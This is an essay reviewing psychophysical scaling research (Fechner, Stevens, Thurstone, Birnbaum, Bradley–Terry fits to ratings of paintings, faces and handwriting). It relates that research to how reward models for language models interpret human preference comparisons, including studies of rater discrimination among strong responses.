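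*About solving the Fechner-Stevens problem* (Romanchak, 2021) goes further and argues that the two laws are equivalent, so there was never a problem to solve. The logarithm does turn every ratio on one scale into a difference on the other. But the laws still differ on whether Z's lead over Y seems larger than X's lead over W, and people may well be able to say which seems larger. The equivalence shows only that we can't learn this from their pairwise choices.

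### The two forms of the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model has the same ambiguity built into it. In terms of the positive strengths v, its formula is

P(A beats B) = v_A / (v_A + v_B)

Dividing the top and bottom of v_A / (v_A + v_B) by v_A gives 1 / (1 + v_B/v_A), so the probability depends only on the ratio of the strengths. Since the reward r is ln v, that ratio equals e^−(r_A − r_B). Substituting it gives the logistic curve again, which depends only on the difference between the rewards.

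A response with a strength of 30 beats one with a strength of 10 in 75% of comparisons, and a response with a strength of 90 beats one with a strength of 30 equally often. The gap in reward is 1.1 for both pairs, but the gap in strength is 20 for the first pair and 60 for the second.

Reward models learn r, but a developer could instead train a network to output v, the exponential of r. That network would predict every choice with the same probability and have the same loss on every label, so we can't determine from the comparisons whether perceived quality corresponds to r or to v. If it corresponds to v, judgement noise multiplies quality instead of adding to it, and the reward is the logarithm of how good a response seems.

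Pairwise choices also don't determine the size of the unit. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility (2026)* notes that multiplying all the utilities and the noise by the same constant leaves every choice probability unchanged, so it sets the noise to a fixed value instead of estimating it. If one group of raters perceived the same qualities as another but judged them with half the noise, the reward gaps fitted to its choices would be twice as large.

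*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization (2026)* proves a similar result for a model of choices between uncertain options, and fixes the unit by setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. For pairwise comparisons, this convention fixes the ends of the scale but not the spacing of the responses between them. The four responses in the table would score 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1 on the equal-noise account, and 0, 0.14, 0.43 and 1 on the proportional one.

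### Torgerson's conjecture

The ambiguity described so far comes from the data, but it might also come from people, who may not distinguish differences from ratios.

In 1872 the Belgian physicist Joseph Plateau described giving eight artists a black disk and a white disk and asking them to paint a grey one midway between them. Narens (2006), in *Symmetry, direct measurement, and Torgerson's conjecture*, recounts that the eight greys were almost identical, although the artists had worked in different light. Brighter light raises the intensity of every disk by the same factor, so the ratios between their intensities stay constant. Plateau assumed that the ratios between the sensations stay constant too, which leads to a power law. In a footnote he admitted that Fechner's formula would also explain the result, through constant differences between sensations, but he preferred ratios because they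 seemed "more rational".

In 1954 the psychologist Wendell Garner asked 18 people to set a tone between two others in loudness. They did this once to make the two differences in loudness equal, and once to make the two ratios equal. If the outer tones had loudnesses of 10 and 40, the correct setting would be 25 under the first instruction and 20 under the second. Thirteen of the 18 chose the same tone both times.

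Warren Torgerson concluded in 1961 that a person "perceives or appreciates but a single quantitative relation between a pair of stimuli" (quoted in Elmasian and Birnbaum, 1984). The experimenter can call that relation a difference or a ratio. If one tone satisfies both of Garner's instructions, a scale built from the "equal difference" settings will be the logarithm of a scale built from the "equal ratio" settings. Choosing between the scales would then be what Torgerson called a "decision, not a discovery".

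A more recent test changes the order of two adjustments. In arithmetic, doubling 5 and then adding 10 gives 20, while adding 10 first and then doubling gives 30. If people treat "twice as loud" and "louder by this much" as the same kind of instruction, the order shouldn't matter. *Cross-modal commutativity of magnitude productions of loudness and brightness* reports that Ellermeier and colleagues found evidence of this for loudness, as Narens had predicted.

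### Birnbaum's experiments

Michael Birnbaum, a psychologist then at the University of Illinois, tested the conjecture by examining how people ranked many pairs. Ratios and differences can rank the same pairs of numbers differently. For example, 4/1 is larger than 7/3, but 4 − 1 is smaller than 7 − 3. If people can follow instructions to judge ratios and instructions to judge differences, the two sets of answers should rank some pairs differently.

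Birnbaum (1980), in *Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments*, reanalysed nine such experiments, on heaviness, loudness, pitch, the darkness of greys and of dot patterns, the likeableness of personality traits, and how far east or west American cities lie. In all nine, the two instructions gave nearly the same ranking, and a model with one operation, subtraction, fitted the answers better than a model with two. That two-operation model used an account of how people use numbers taken from earlier research. When Birnbaum let this part vary freely, the model fitted better, but in most experiments only with values so extreme that its predictions were hard to tell from those of the one-operation model.

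The experiment with cities suggests why people can give orderly "ratio" answers without perceiving ratios. Participants were asked how many times as easterly one city is as another, such as Philadelphia compared with San Francisco. The question has no meaningful answer because easterliness has no zero, yet a ratio model fitted their responses well. Birnbaum attributes this to the examples in the instructions, which ran from 12.5 ("one eighth") through 100 ("equal") to 800 ("eight times"). Someone who perceives only distances can match equal distances to equal steps along this series, and the resulting numbers will look like ratios.

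If this is right, changing the examples should change the answers. In experiments by Clairice Veit, people judged the same greys with different examples. The largest average answer was 531 when the examples stopped at 400, and 735 when they went up to 800. The main result doesn't depend on people answering with numbers, however. Rose and Birnbaum (1975), in *Judgments of differences and ratios of numerals*, had people answer by dividing a line, and the two instructions still produced nearly identical answers.

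### Comparing pairs of pairs

Rankings of single pairs can show that people use one operation, but not which one. To find out which, Birnbaum and others asked people to compare one pair with another pair. Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978), in *Nonmetric tests of ratio vs. subtractive theories of stimulus comparison*, asked 23 students how much they would like people described by single adjectives, such as "cruel", "thrifty" or "sincere". Likeableness has no physical measure, so it is closer than loudness to the quality of a written response.

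The students did six tasks. Two were the usual "ratio" and "difference" judgements. In the other four they judged the ratio of two ratios, the difference between two differences, the difference between two ratios, and the ratio of two differences. Taking logarithms turns a ratio of ratios into a difference of differences, so both give the same rank order, and those two tasks alone can't show whether the students compared adjectives by ratios or by differences. If the first two adjectives are equally likeable, a ratio of differences is zero whatever the second pair is. Otherwise, whether it is positive or negative, a smaller difference in the second pair moves it further from zero. No rescaling turns this pattern into a difference of differences.

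The students' answers to the ratio-of-differences task showed this pattern. In the other three pair-of-pairs tasks, their answers fitted a difference of differences, whatever they were told to do. Hagerty and Birnbaum concluded that people compare two adjectives by subtraction, and can then compare those differences by either a ratio or a difference. Veit reached the same conclusion in *Can people compare stimulus information by a ratio operation*. This makes sense because a difference has a natural zero (two people who are equally likeable) even when likeableness itself has none.

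Scales based on the ratio reading also conflicted with the students' judgements of differences. The "ratio" answers gave "sincere" a value of 2.67, "excited" 1.45, "thrifty" 1.40 and "mean" 0.36. The gap between "sincere" and "excited" (1.22) should therefore be larger than the gap between "thrifty" and "mean" (1.04), but most students judged the second gap to be larger.

The conclusion depends on the premise that an adjective has the same perceived value in every task. Hagerty and Birnbaum acknowledge that a modified ratio theory, which replaces each subtraction with a ratio and applies exponentials throughout, reproduces all six rankings equally well. They reject it because it needs two different scales for the same adjectives and a complicated formula for ratios of differences. So the evidence for subtraction is good, but it rests partly on a preference for the simpler theory.

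Even if people compare responses by subtraction, a reward is proportional to perceived quality only if the noise is also equal. Birnbaum's method can be used to study the comparison, but to test the noise, one would then have to check the method's scale against a scale fitted to choices. If the two scales differ by more than a choice of unit and zero, the noise isn't equal.

### The 2018 re-examination

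Grace, Morton and colleagues (2018), in *Ratios and differences in perceptual comparison*, suspected that the problem came from asking people to use numbers and mathematical ideas. They showed people pairs of stimuli that differed in brightness, number of dots or circle area, and asked them to click somewhere along a bar, without mentioning ratios or differences. After each click, feedback showed the correct position, which depended on the ratio of the two stimuli for some people and on the difference for others.

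If people perceived only one relation, at least one group should have struggled. Both groups did well, with average correlations of 0.94 or higher between a person's responses and the correct ones. In about half of the individual cases, the relation a person had not been learning also helped predict their responses. Grace and colleagues concluded that Torgerson's conjecture is false for this task and that people automatically compute both relations.

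To check whether people had just memorised where to click for each pair, Morton, Grice and colleagues (2024), in *Non-symbolic estimation of big and small ratios with accurate and noisy feedback*, added a fixed random error to each pair's feedback. Someone who had memorised positions would reproduce the errors, but most people tended to discount them, which suggests that they had learned the underlying relation.

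People in the 2024 experiments also leaned towards differences. With accurate feedback, 13 of the 20 people who trained on differences used only differences, but 28 of the 38 who trained on ratios used both. This fits the earlier literature, which Morton and colleagues say has no clear consensus but mostly favours a single operation, usually differences.

These experiments refute the conjecture as a claim about what people can learn to do. They are weaker evidence about what people do without feedback, and Morton and colleagues caution that feedback may have hidden people's natural tendency. A rater comparing two essays gets no such feedback, and nobody could compute the correct ratio or difference from the texts. Birnbaum's experiments are closer to preference labelling because people judged without being trained towards a physical answer.

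### Data that could break the tie

The most direct way to get the extra data is to show a rater four responses and ask whether Z's lead over Y is larger than X's lead over W. Answers should split evenly under the equal-noise account in the table, while most raters should pick Z's lead under the proportional account. Knoblauch describes software for this type of experiment, which is called difference scaling. The software fits a scale to people's answers, using an assumed model of the noise in their comparisons of differences, and tests whether the answers are consistent with that scale.

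The method assumes that people compare the leads by subtraction. Petrusic, Baranski and Kennedy found support for this assumption. They asked people which of two remembered pairs of lengths was more similar, and the answers satisfied the conditions that subtraction requires. If raters compared essays by ratios instead, Z's lead over Y would seem equal to X's lead over W even on the proportional account, so an even split would be hard to interpret. A clear majority for Z's lead would be more informative, because it would contradict equal noise on the scale that people use to compare leads.

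Ratings are cheaper to collect. If raters gave the four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 10, that would seem to favour the equal-noise account, but the inference holds only if raters space their numbers evenly. *Measuring the Unmeasurable (2025)*, a study of wellbeing surveys, tested whether people do this but could not determine exactly how their spacing departs from even. It recommends that analysts routinely check whether their conclusions hold under other spacings that preserve the order.

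The noise measured from repeated ratings depends on the spacing of the rating scale, because stretching part of the scale stretches the noise there too. We can therefore use ratings to test Ekman's law only if we already trust their spacing. Eisler also found that variation within one person and variation between people can depend on magnitude in different ways, so disagreement among raters can't replace repeated judgements of the same response by one rater.

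Response times are another possibility, since people tend to decide faster when the options are further apart. *Time will tell (2018)* works out what one can infer from choices and decision times together. If raters chose Z over Y as often as X over W, but much faster, this would suggest that Z's lead is larger, assuming that the same difference produces the same speed at every level of quality. Raters who compared responses by ratios would be equally fast for both pairs, as they would be on the equal-noise account.

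Trade-offs are the remaining option. A rater could choose between getting response Y for certain and taking a gamble that yields Z with some probability and W otherwise. On the equal-noise account, the gamble should become as attractive as Y when the chance of getting Z is 67%. On the proportional account, 43% should be enough. (Asking what people would pay for a better response is also a trade-off, with its own assumption about the value of money.)

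This requires raters to weigh outcomes by their probabilities and to have no dislike of risk beyond what perceived quality already explains. A cautious rater might demand a 67% chance of Z even if the four responses seemed to be worth 10, 20, 40 and 80. Noise is also a problem. *Risk Aversion Reversals (2026)* proves that, for common families of preferences and any noise of the usual additive kind, some gambles make the more cautious of two people appear less cautious. The proof adjusts the gambles until the options are almost equally attractive, so that noise largely determines the choices. Inferring the spacing of perceived quality from gambles therefore still requires a model of the noise.

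## Experiments that put liking, beauty and value on a scale

Pairwise choices alone can't show whether perceived quality corresponds to the reward r or to its exponential, the Bradley–Terry strength v, but combining them with direct judgements of each item might. Several psychologists have asked people for both, which lets us plot one scale against the other.

### Paintings and faces

For *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, Kattner and Gast (2022) recruited 145 people online to judge 20 abstract paintings by four little-known artists. Each person first rated every painting on a 21-point scale from −10 ("totally dislike") to +10 ("totally like"). They then saw all 190 possible pairs and were asked to click on the painting they liked better in each, before rating the paintings again. The analysis excluded one person who chose more or less at random, leaving 144.

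The Bradley–Terry model predicts 190 win rates from 20 scores, and its predictions fit the data for the paintings well. A test for misfit gave a p-value of 0.63, so if the model were correct, chance alone would produce deviations at least this large 63% of the time.

The fitted strength of the most liked painting was 16.6 times that of the least liked, which means the model puts the odds of someone choosing it over the least liked at 16.6 to 1, or a 94% chance. Of the 144 people, 137 (95%) chose it. Kattner and Gast take the ratio to mean that people liked the top painting more than 16 times as much as the bottom one. But each person judged each pair only once, so these win rates mostly reflect disagreement between people. If everyone had shared the same taste, the ratio would have been far larger, even if nobody had liked the top painting any more.

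The second experiment used 197 recruits and 20 photographs of young adults, ten women and ten men. This time the Bradley–Terry model failed on the pooled choices (p = 0.003). Elimination by aspects did better. This model assumes that people pick a feature that only one of the two items has, and choose that item. Shared features can't affect the choice, so the gender of a face matters only when a woman's face is paired with a man's, an effect that one fixed score per face can't reproduce.

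When Kattner and Gast analysed female and male raters separately, the Bradley–Terry model fitted each group (p = 0.70 for both), although misfit is harder to detect in smaller groups. The two groups ranked the faces slightly differently. Preference datasets for language models also pool raters, so a single score per response may fit the pooled judgements poorly even if it would fit each group's judgements well.

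Under the Bradley–Terry model, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C more often than A beats B or B beats C. This rule failed in 206 of 1,140 sets of three for the paintings and 200 for the faces, so a simple count of inconsistencies would not have revealed the problem.

### Ratings against fitted scores

For the paintings, the average ratings rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry strength. The logarithm explained 89% of the variance in the ratings people gave before the comparisons and 97% in the ratings they gave afterwards. For the faces, Kattner and Gast used strengths from the elimination-by-aspects model instead, and the figures were 93% and 98%.

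The reward is the logarithm of the strength, so the painting ratings were nearly linear in the quantity that reward models learn. The two extreme paintings had average ratings of −3.1 and 3.4, a difference of about 1.6 points for each doubling of strength. A reward gap of one JND corresponded to about 2.6 points in the first round of ratings but only 1.9 in the second, when people used a narrower part of the scale.

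If people had found it harder to choose between two well-liked paintings than between two disliked ones with the same difference in ratings, the reward gaps between well-liked paintings would have been too small relative to the rating gaps, and the plot would have steepened at the top instead of staying straight. The logarithmic fit is close enough that a large effect of this kind is unlikely.

Kattner and Gast's results are only weak evidence, however, against a power function with a small exponent. They report an R² of 0.89 or 0.97 for the logarithm but give no figure for a rival curve, and many curves look alike over a 16.6-fold range. If the 20 paintings were evenly spaced in reward and the ratings followed the logarithm exactly, a square root of the strength would still explain about 96% of the variance, and a straight line in the strength would explain 88%.

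Kattner and Gast also give a formula for turning ratings back into strengths, but it works less well. For the first round, the formula is strength = 4.31 + 0.47 × exp(rating), which explains 72% of the variance. It can't produce a value below 4.31, although the least liked painting has a strength of 1. Inverting the logarithmic curve would be a better way to get strengths from ratings.

The straight line has two possible interpretations. If people's ratings report their liking accurately, liking is proportional to the reward. This favours the logarithmic form, in which perceived quality is ln v and judgement noise is equal for every item. Kattner and Gast instead take v as the true measure of liking and conclude that ratings compress it, so differences between ratings don't directly measure differences in liking. By Eisler's equivalence, the choices fit both interpretations equally well.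 The Bradley–Terry fit supports the claim that one scale describes the choices, but it doesn't show that v is the scale on which people feel their liking.

The ratings also varied less for the most liked item than for the least liked. Their standard deviation was 4.6 points for the least liked painting and 4.0 for the most liked. Among people who rated the faces only after comparing them, it was 4.0 points for the face with the lowest average rating and 2.9 for the face with the highest. One might expect the opposite if judgement noise grew with perceived quality. But I would not put much weight on this, because the spread measures disagreement between people, and the limit of +10 leaves less room for ratings to vary upward when people already like an item.

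### Handwriting in the 1920s

Attempts to measure beauty are almost as old as psychophysics. In 1871, Fechner studied how pleasing people found geometric figures. According to *Psychophysical measurement of the judged seriousness of crimes and severity of punishments* (Gescheider, Catlin and Fontana, 1982), he carried over the assumption that pairs of items that are equally easy to tell apart are equally different. Thurstone kept that assumption and often used handwriting as the example.

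Kate Hevner, who worked under Thurstone's supervision in Chicago, ran the most direct early test of whether the method of judging changes the scale. In her study, *An Empirical Study of Three Psychophysical Methods*, 320 people, from schoolchildren to handwriting experts, wrote "A very good explanation" on a card. Then 370 students judged the handwriting in three ways. They sorted 72 of the cards into 11 piles from best to worst, ranked 20 of those 72, and compared all 190 pairs of those 20.

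Hevner turned each person's ranking into pairs, much as OpenAI later did with the InstructGPT rankings, and applied Case V of Thurstone's law to both these pairs and those from separate comparisons. The two resulting scales were linearly related, though their units differed in size by 18%. This supports the use of rankings, which take less work to collect than separate comparisons.

The pile-sorting scale, by contrast, followed a curve when plotted against either of the others. Sorting into piles is a form of rating, so this seems to conflict with the straight line for paintings. What Hevner calls the "end effect" explains part of the difference. A judge has no pile above the best one, so judgements of the finest specimens bunch up at the limit. The paintings mostly avoided this because their average ratings stayed far from −10 and +10.

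The studies also covered different ranges of quality. Hevner's paired-comparison scale ran from 0 to 7.69 in units of judgement noise, while the 16.6-fold range of the paintings is a little over 2 of those units. A relationship that curves over nearly 8 units can easily look straight over 2. If raters give most strong responses a 9 or a 10, their ratings may resemble Hevner's top pile more than the results for the paintings.

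A gap of 7.69 units implies that the worst specimen would beat the best in fewer than one comparison in ten million, a rate too low for a panel of 370 people to establish. Hevner got the 7.69 figure by adding up the gaps between neighbouring specimens, leaving out win rates of 97% or more, or 3% or less, as too unreliable. The model's predicted win rates differed from the observed ones by only 2.4 percentage points on average, but the length of the whole scale still depends on the assumption of equal noise, which Hevner listed for further study.

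Eisler later traced the disagreement between ratings and Case V scales to the difference between variation within one person and variation between people.

Neither Hevner nor Thurstone compared these scales with magnitude estimates. Thurstone explains in *The Measurement of Value* that he avoided asking people how good a specimen is because they "vary tremendously in their use of superlatives". He also thought that people who try to sort specimens into equally spaced piles don't succeed.

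Comparisons are also sensitive to wording. Thurstone describes how a student, Eggan, asked groups of people different questions about the same pairs of nationalities, such as which they would rather associate with and which they would rather have their sister marry. The choice proportions differed a good deal between questions, but the order of the nationalities hardly changed. Thurstone thought the question mainly affected how noisy the judgements were. If that is right, changing the labelling instructions could widen or narrow every reward gap without changing which responses people think are better.

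### Magnitude estimates point the other way

Around 1960 Gösta Ekman and Teodor Künnapas, in Stockholm, began asking people to judge ratios, such as how many times as good one specimen of handwriting is as another. According to Gescheider and colleagues, the Stockholm group used this method to scale handwriting, drawings of a tree, the political importance of 11 Swedish monarchs, the seriousness of immoral acts and the prestige of occupations.

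Ekman reported in 1962 that a Case V scale of moral judgements was approximately the logarithm of the scale from ratio estimates. His experiments with Künnapas pointed to the same relation for other kinds of item. In *A metric for the social consensus* (1966), Stevens reviewed the measurement of attitudes and social judgements for a wider scientific audience. He regarded magnitude estimates as the proper measure of an impression, and a scale built from paired comparisons as roughly the logarithm of those estimates.

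This reverses the conclusion from the paintings. If raters behave like the people in these experiments, they will give the four responses W, X, Y and Z from the previous section evenly spaced ratings, perhaps 1, 2, 3 and 4. If asked for ratios, the same raters might answer 10, 20, 40 and 80. The ratings would support the equal-noise account and the ratios would support the proportional one, even though the same people judged the same responses.

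The two kinds of direct judgement, ratings and magnitude estimates, often disagree. *Malleability of "Ratio" Judgments of Occupational Prestige* describes a study by Wegener in which 1,796 people judged 16 occupations, and the ratings were again not linearly related to the magnitude estimates. Birnbaum recounts that Stevens blamed the ratings, arguing that they are biased and that people can't compute differences.

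Birnbaum's experiments suggest that magnitude estimates are less trustworthy than plain ratings. If "ratio" answers are exponentials of perceived differences, their logarithm will match the reward, as Ekman found, and so will plain ratings, as Kattner and Gast found. A single impression proportional to the reward would explain both results.

Critics objected that ratings and magnitude estimates aren't exactly exponentially related in every experiment. Hagerty and Birnbaum reply that an exact relation shouldn't be expected, because the way people turn impressions into numbers depends on the range and spacing of the items and how often each appears. This defence is reasonable, but it also weakens the case for ratings, which depend on the same details.

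*Measuring the intensity of emotions* (2024) criticises rating scales for coarse resolution, random error and people's reluctance to use the extremes, and calls the claim that magnitude estimation yields a ratio scale highly questionable. It favours difference scaling instead. In the studies it summarises, scales of emotional intensity built this way appeared to meet the main conditions for an interval scale.

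The evidence slightly favours the equal-noise account, mainly because Birnbaum's account needs fewer special assumptions about how people use numbers. But Stevens' reading is still possible. People might feel their liking on the scale v, report it accurately as ratios and compress it when they rate.

### Dots, prison sentences and money

A few kinds of judgement depend on something physical that can be measured, such as the number of dots in a stippled drawing, which is made entirely of dots. In *Quantifying Visual Abstraction Quality for Computer-Generated Illustrations*, Spicker, Götz-Hahn and colleagues made versions of six images at 20 densities, from 1% to 100% of a reference number of dots. For each pair of versions, 50 online workers saw both alongside the original and judged which represented it better, on a five-point scale with a neutral option.

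Spicker and colleagues fitted Thurstone's model with equal noise and plotted the scores against dot density. A logarithmic curve explained about 96% of the variance, and nearly the same curve fitted all six images. On this curve, doubling the dots adds 0.5 to the score, so the drawing with twice as many dots has a 69% chance of winning, whether the other drawing has 1,000 dots or 5,000.

They link the result to the Weber–Fechner law, but the choices support only Weber's part of it. The logarithm comes from assuming equal noise, and assuming proportional noise would have given a power function.

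Workers chose the neutral option more often when both drawings were dense. Weber's law predicts more ties for these pairs because the highest densities were closer together in relative terms. The two lowest densities were 1% and 2%, a doubling, and the two highest were 90% and 100%, an increase of only 11%. The extra ties therefore don't necessarily mean that workers were worse at telling dense drawings apart for a given relative difference.

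A separate comparison avoids this problem. Workers compared pairs of drawings of equal density, one with dots of a single size and the other with larger dots in dark areas. They generally preferred the varied dots, but the preference weakened as the density rose. It was also weak at the lowest densities, where both drawings were poor. So the same improvement in technique affected preferences less when the drawings were already good, although we can't tell from the choices whether the drawings seemed more alike or the judgements became noisier.

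Prison sentences give a different curve. Gescheider and colleagues had 17 people squeeze a hand-held device as hard as a crime seemed serious, for 22 crimes, and then do the same for the severity of 14 prison terms. Another 27 people gave numbers for the crimes. The two methods agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.96. The judged severity of a prison term grew roughly as the square root of its length:

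severity = 0.7 + 2.6 × √years

Each term in the table is about 25 times as long as the one above it. The severities follow from the formula.

| Prison term | Judged severity | Logarithm of judged severity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days (0.04 years) | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 25 years | 13.7 | 2.6 |

If severity were a logarithm of time, the two steps in the middle column would be equal. They are 2.1 and 10.4, so Stevens' power law appears to fit much better. But if people's numbers are exponentials of what they feel, as Birnbaum's work suggests, the last column is the better one to use. Its steps are 1.0 and 1.4, much closer to the equal steps that Fechner's logarithm predicts. Even with a good physical measure, then, which law fits better depends on what people's numbers mean.

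The seriousness of the crimes followed the same square-root curve when plotted against their maximum sentences, but much more loosely. Child abandonment carried a maximum of 4 years and scored 12.3, close to the scores of crimes with a maximum of 25 years. An earlier Pennsylvania study by Sellin and Wolfgang found an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5. But a maximum sentence is itself a legislature's opinion of a crime, so this curve relates one set of judgements to another.

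Money can also be measured exactly, but Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2024) point out in *Bargaining via Weber's law* that a just-noticeable difference in money is better described as a change people tolerate than as one they fail to perceive. Someone buying a house may ignore a difference of a month's salary but can still see which price is lower. Even if this tolerance grew in proportion to the price, that wouldn't show that the value of money grows as a logarithm. The paper's bargaining theory assumes diminishing returns to money and doesn't fit a curve to them.

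### From paintings to written responses

Nearly all of these results are averages over people. Kattner and Gast recorded only one choice per person for each pair, so their data contain no individual win rates. A straight line through the averages could hide individual curves that bend in different directions. People can differ widely. When Gescheider and colleagues measured how each person's sense of effort grew with grip force, the exponents ranged from 0.80 to 3.00.

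Averages also mix up how many people prefer an item with how much they prefer it. For the paintings, the two went together, since the pairs people agreed on most also had the largest gaps in ratings. This may not hold for written responses. Almost everyone would choose an essay without a spelling mistake over the same essay with one, while a bold change to its argument might please some readers enormously and annoy others. Correcting the spelling could then produce a larger reward gap than changing the argument, but a smaller difference in ratings.

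The experimenters used small sets, usually of about 20 items, chosen to be comparable. Kattner and Gast picked paintings of similar complexity, and Hevner told the judges to consider only neatness and the regularity of the slant and letters. A language model's responses differ in accuracy, tone, length and much else, so one scale is less likely to describe the choices between them. Just one added feature had this effect with the faces.

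People could also take in these items at a glance. In the painting experiment, 190 comparisons and 40 ratings took about 12 minutes, or roughly three seconds per judgement. Hevner's cards all carried the same four words, and the judges had only to decide how good the handwriting was. None of these experiments tested judgements like comparing two long answers to a technical question, which requires reading both, remembering the first while judging the second, and perhaps checking facts.

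## Do people and reward models discriminate less well among strong responses?

An early result on longer texts suggests that reward models do discriminate less well among strong responses, though it has several possible explanations. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained reward models, which they call preference models, on crowdworkers' choices between two replies in a conversation. They counted a model as correct when it gave the higher score to the reply the crowdworker had chosen. When they kept only pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold.

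According to Bai and colleagues, this result combines three effects. Telling sophisticated replies apart may be harder and require a more capable model. The training data contain few excellent replies. Two replies that both score highly also tend to have closer scores than a random pair.

### How much smaller gaps can explain

Smaller gaps between responses would lower accuracy even if raters and models discriminated equally well at every level of quality. The table shows how often the reward would predict a choice correctly if rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the Bradley–Terry model described people's choices perfectly.

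| Pairs included | Average gap in reward | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1.1 | 73% |
| Both replies above average | 0.7 | 65% |
| Both replies in the top sixth | 0.5 | 61% |

Only the size of the gaps changes from row to row. The 73% is close to the accuracy that Ouyang and colleagues reported for InstructGPT's reward models, so a standard deviation of 1 is plausible. We should therefore expect accuracy to fall as the threshold rises, and only a steeper fall than the table shows would need another explanation.

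Bai and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the gap in score. For models trained only on helpfulness data, the results lay very close to the Bradley–Terry curve. But the plot pools pairs from every level of quality, so it doesn't show whether a gap of 1 still corresponds to 73% accuracy among the best replies. The same plot for high-scoring pairs alone would show how much of the fall in accuracy comes from smaller gaps.

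The shortage of excellent examples is a problem with the reward model's training, and more data could fix it. Bai and colleagues partly addressed it by retraining their models about once a week on new comparisons, which added replies at the upper end of the quality range.

The greater difficulty of judging sophisticated replies resembles Weber's law only if the same improvement is harder to notice in a strong reply than in a weak one. But strong replies may also differ from each other in ways that take more knowledge to judge, such as whether a proof has a gap. In that case, the difficulty comes from the subject matter, and a rater who knew the subject might not have it.

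Accuracy depends on the raters as well as the model, because it is measured against the raters' choices. If people choose the more popular of two strong replies only 65% of the time, no model can predict more than 65% of their choices. Bai and colleagues also dropped every comparison in which the crowdworker reported the weakest available preference. If near-ties are more common among strong replies, this removed more of the hardest pairs among those replies, and accuracy would have fallen more steeply without it.

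### A test that would separate the explanations

To separate these explanations, researchers could compare pairs with the same gap in quality at different levels of quality. They would need to measure the gap separately from the choices, since the test is meant to explain those choices. Raters could judge which of two pairs has the larger gap, as in difference scaling. The same raters would then choose between the responses in each pair several times, with breaks long enough to forget their earlier answers, so that researchers don't mistake differences in taste between raters for noise in their judgements.

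A simpler experiment would add the same factual error to a weak answer and a strong one, then count how often raters prefer each original to the copy with the error. The result would be useful, but an error may stand out more in an otherwise perfect answer, so the two gaps in perceived quality might not be equal.

In either version, a researcher would need about 1,250 independent judgements at each quality level to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% correct on pairs of weak responses to 70% on pairs of strong ones.

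Spicker and colleagues used a fairly similar design to compare dot sizes at different densities, but they did not separately measure how different the drawings seemed.

### Lawyers comparing answers at three levels

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of legal work, partly addresses this question for written responses. It used 30 tasks typical of large US law firms, such as summarising a credit agreement or drafting objections to a subpoena. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels of quality: intermediate, good and excellent. The prompts set the level by asking for more or less of six attributes at once, including depth of analysis, precision and completeness.

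The raters were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer either compared the three answers in pairs or scored each against a rubric, a list of specific criteria that add or subtract points.

Individual choices were noisy, with the lawyers picking the answer from the higher level in about 67% of 1,530 comparisons. When Yang and colleagues pooled the choices for each task with a Bradley–Terry model, good scored above intermediate in 28 of the 30 tasks, and excellent scored above good in 25.

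Weaker discrimination at the top would produce this pattern, but a difference of three tasks could easily be due to chance. The comparison also assumes that the two steps are the same size. To check the answers, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, to compare adjacent levels. It chose excellent over good in 69 of 100 comparisons and good over intermediate in 67, which suggests that the steps are about equal. But when GPT-5.4 judged the same answers the lawyers judged, its pooled choices ranked good above intermediate in 26 tasks and excellent above good in only 17. The two checks gave different results for the top step, so its size is uncertain.

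Length is a further complication, because the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. In a typical task, the excellent answer was 1.38 times as long as the good one, and the good answer was 1.41 times as long as the intermediate one. If the lawyers judged partly by length, Weber's law for length would predict similar success on both steps, regardless of how well they perceived differences in legal quality.

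A follow-up suggests that length mattered a good deal. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 pairs again after Claude had rewritten the weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one. They chose the excellent answer in 44% of these pairs, down from 70% originally. Yang and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the excellent answers' original advantage over chance was associated with length. Preferring longer answers need not be a bias, because they may contain more useful analysis.

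The rubric scores can also be checked for a ceiling effect, in which nearly every answer earns full marks and the rubrics can't separate good answers from excellent ones. Yang and colleagues found no general ceiling effect among the lawyers, whose scores were spread widely over the available range. This finding about rubric scores doesn't show that pairwise choices were equally reliable at every level.

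The rubrics still separated the quality levels poorly, and scored excellent answers above good ones in only 16 of the 30 tasks. Two answers usually earned the same number of points on any single criterion.

| Levels compared | Higher level earned more | Tie | Higher level earned fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and intermediate | 13.1% | 75.2% | 11.7% |
| Excellent and good | 13.3% | 75.7% | 11.1% |
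| Excellent and intermediate | 14.1% | 75.4% | 10.5% |

Excellent and good answers tied almost exactly as often as good and intermediate ones. This is only weak evidence against poorer discrimination at the top, because the tie rate hardly depended on the difference in quality. Excellent and intermediate answers, which are two steps apart, tied just as often as answers one step apart. Many criteria probably reward a specific point that both answers either included or left out.

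JudgmentBench can't show how consistently one person judges the same pair of answers, because each lawyer compared a given pair only once in the main study. Claude also wrote 50 versions of every answer, so two lawyers almost never compared the same two texts.

### Agreement and ties

Developers often have several people label the same data, so figures for agreement between raters are easier to find than repeated judgements from one person. In JudgmentBench, a lawyer's choice matched the majority choice of the other lawyers 66% of the time. In Bai and colleagues' study, Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time, while InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

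These figures come from different tasks, raters and methods of calculation, so they don't establish that agreement declines as models improve. The lawyers, for example, mostly judged different versions of the answers, so their 66% reflects agreement about levels of quality rather than about particular texts.

Tie rates are also hard to interpret. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. For each of 6,000 questions, three annotators compared a watermarked answer with an unwatermarked one from the same model. The result was a tie for 79% of the questions, including those on which all three annotators gave different verdicts.

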